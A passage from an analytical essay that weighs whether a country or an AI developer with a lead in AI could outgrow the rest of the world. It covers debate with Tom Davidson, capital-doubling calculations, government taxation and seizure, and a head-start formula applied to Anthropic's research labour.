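In the online discussion of Forethought's analysis, one commenter argued that copying would be much too slow, because leaks, spying and reverse engineering would still happen at human speed. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that copying a product should speed up at least as much as inventing it. The commenter answered that a follower's AI would be months behind. Davidson then estimated that during a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He accepted that Germany might be unable to catch up while that lasted, but thought it might catch up afterwards if industry took many years to transform.

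The commenter's point is strong only if the leader keeps its best AI to itself. If the leader sells access, followers would do their copying with AI as good as the leader's.

Outgrowing other countries also might not mean controlling them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. Another reply was that a country with such an economic lead would eventually have the technology to disable its rivals' weapons.

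The summary of Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* claims that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The number may come from the roughly 30 years that rich economies have taken to double. The claim doesn't work as a general rule, because it would put the United States more than a century ahead of Russia.

### A firm inside a state

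A company would find it harder to exceed the rest of the world, mainly because it owns so little physical capital. In Davidson's first calculation, a developer with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a competitor catches up. Its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Davidson thought this unlikely because he expected the first robot-run industry to take about a year to double.

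The discussion made him less confident. He now thinks the race should start later, when a software explosion is ending and the developer has much more capable AI. In the version he finds most plausible, the developer has a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital, and the first doubling takes a month. The capital would have to double 11 times, which would fit into six months if each doubling took 13% less time than the one before. He still thinks the developer would probably not manage this.

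Suppliers could demand much of the profit. ASML, for example, could refuse a bad offer and wait six months for the second-best developer. The commenter suggested that the leader could hire ASML's staff and buy from its suppliers. Davidson thought this would still take many months, because ASML had built its factories from many years of those suppliers' output. This seems right, and such a delay would use up the whole lead.

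Governments could slow the company down even more easily. Suppose a state in the first calculation taxes away 30% of what the company would otherwise reinvest. The company's capital then doubles every 1.4 months instead of every month. After nine months the company has about $79 trillion, or 16% of the total, instead of more than half. Countries that host its factories could tax them as well.

A government could also restrict the company's sales, break it up or seize it, and would have strong reasons to do so if the company's factories could produce weapons. The Pentagon used a mild form of this power in 2026 when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic had to challenge in court. A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse trades that would help competitors, whereas a country's firms compete with each other to make such trades. If the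 government supported the company instead of restricting it, the two together might be able to do what Davidson describes for a country.

### A race with a head start

A leader can pass half only if it closes the gap before others start to grow as fast. Suppose that its capacity doubles at regular intervals while everyone else's stays constant, and that the others begin to grow at the same rate after a certain lag. The leader passes half during its head start if

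head start / doubling time > log₂(size of the rest / size of the leader)

The right-hand side is the number of doublings the leader needs, which is about 2.8 for the sevenfold gap in research labour and 10.8 for the 1,770-fold gap in output.

| Head start | Slowest doubling time that passes half of AI research labour | Slowest doubling time that passes half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 43 days | 11 days |
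| 1 year | 4.3 months | 34 days |
| 3 years | 13 months | 3.3 months |

Anthropic has 21,000 workers' worth of research labour, and the rest of the world has 150,000. Anthropic's head start might be four months, about the lag between the best closed and open models. If its research labour doubled every month while the others' stayed constant, Anthropic would pass half of the world total after 2.8 months and have 69% by the end of the head start. If it doubled every two months, Anthropic would have only 36% by then. These shares would stay the same if both sides then grew exponentially at the same rate. If growth sped up with size, as in Davidson's law, a leader with 69% would pull further ahead, while one with 36% would fall behind, provided the others shared their research.

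Anthropic's research labour seems to have doubled about every four months between early 2025 and March 2026. Its staff grew about threefold in that time, and its researchers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Doubling every four months is much slower than the doubling every 43 days that a four-month head start requires, and other developers' research labour was growing too.
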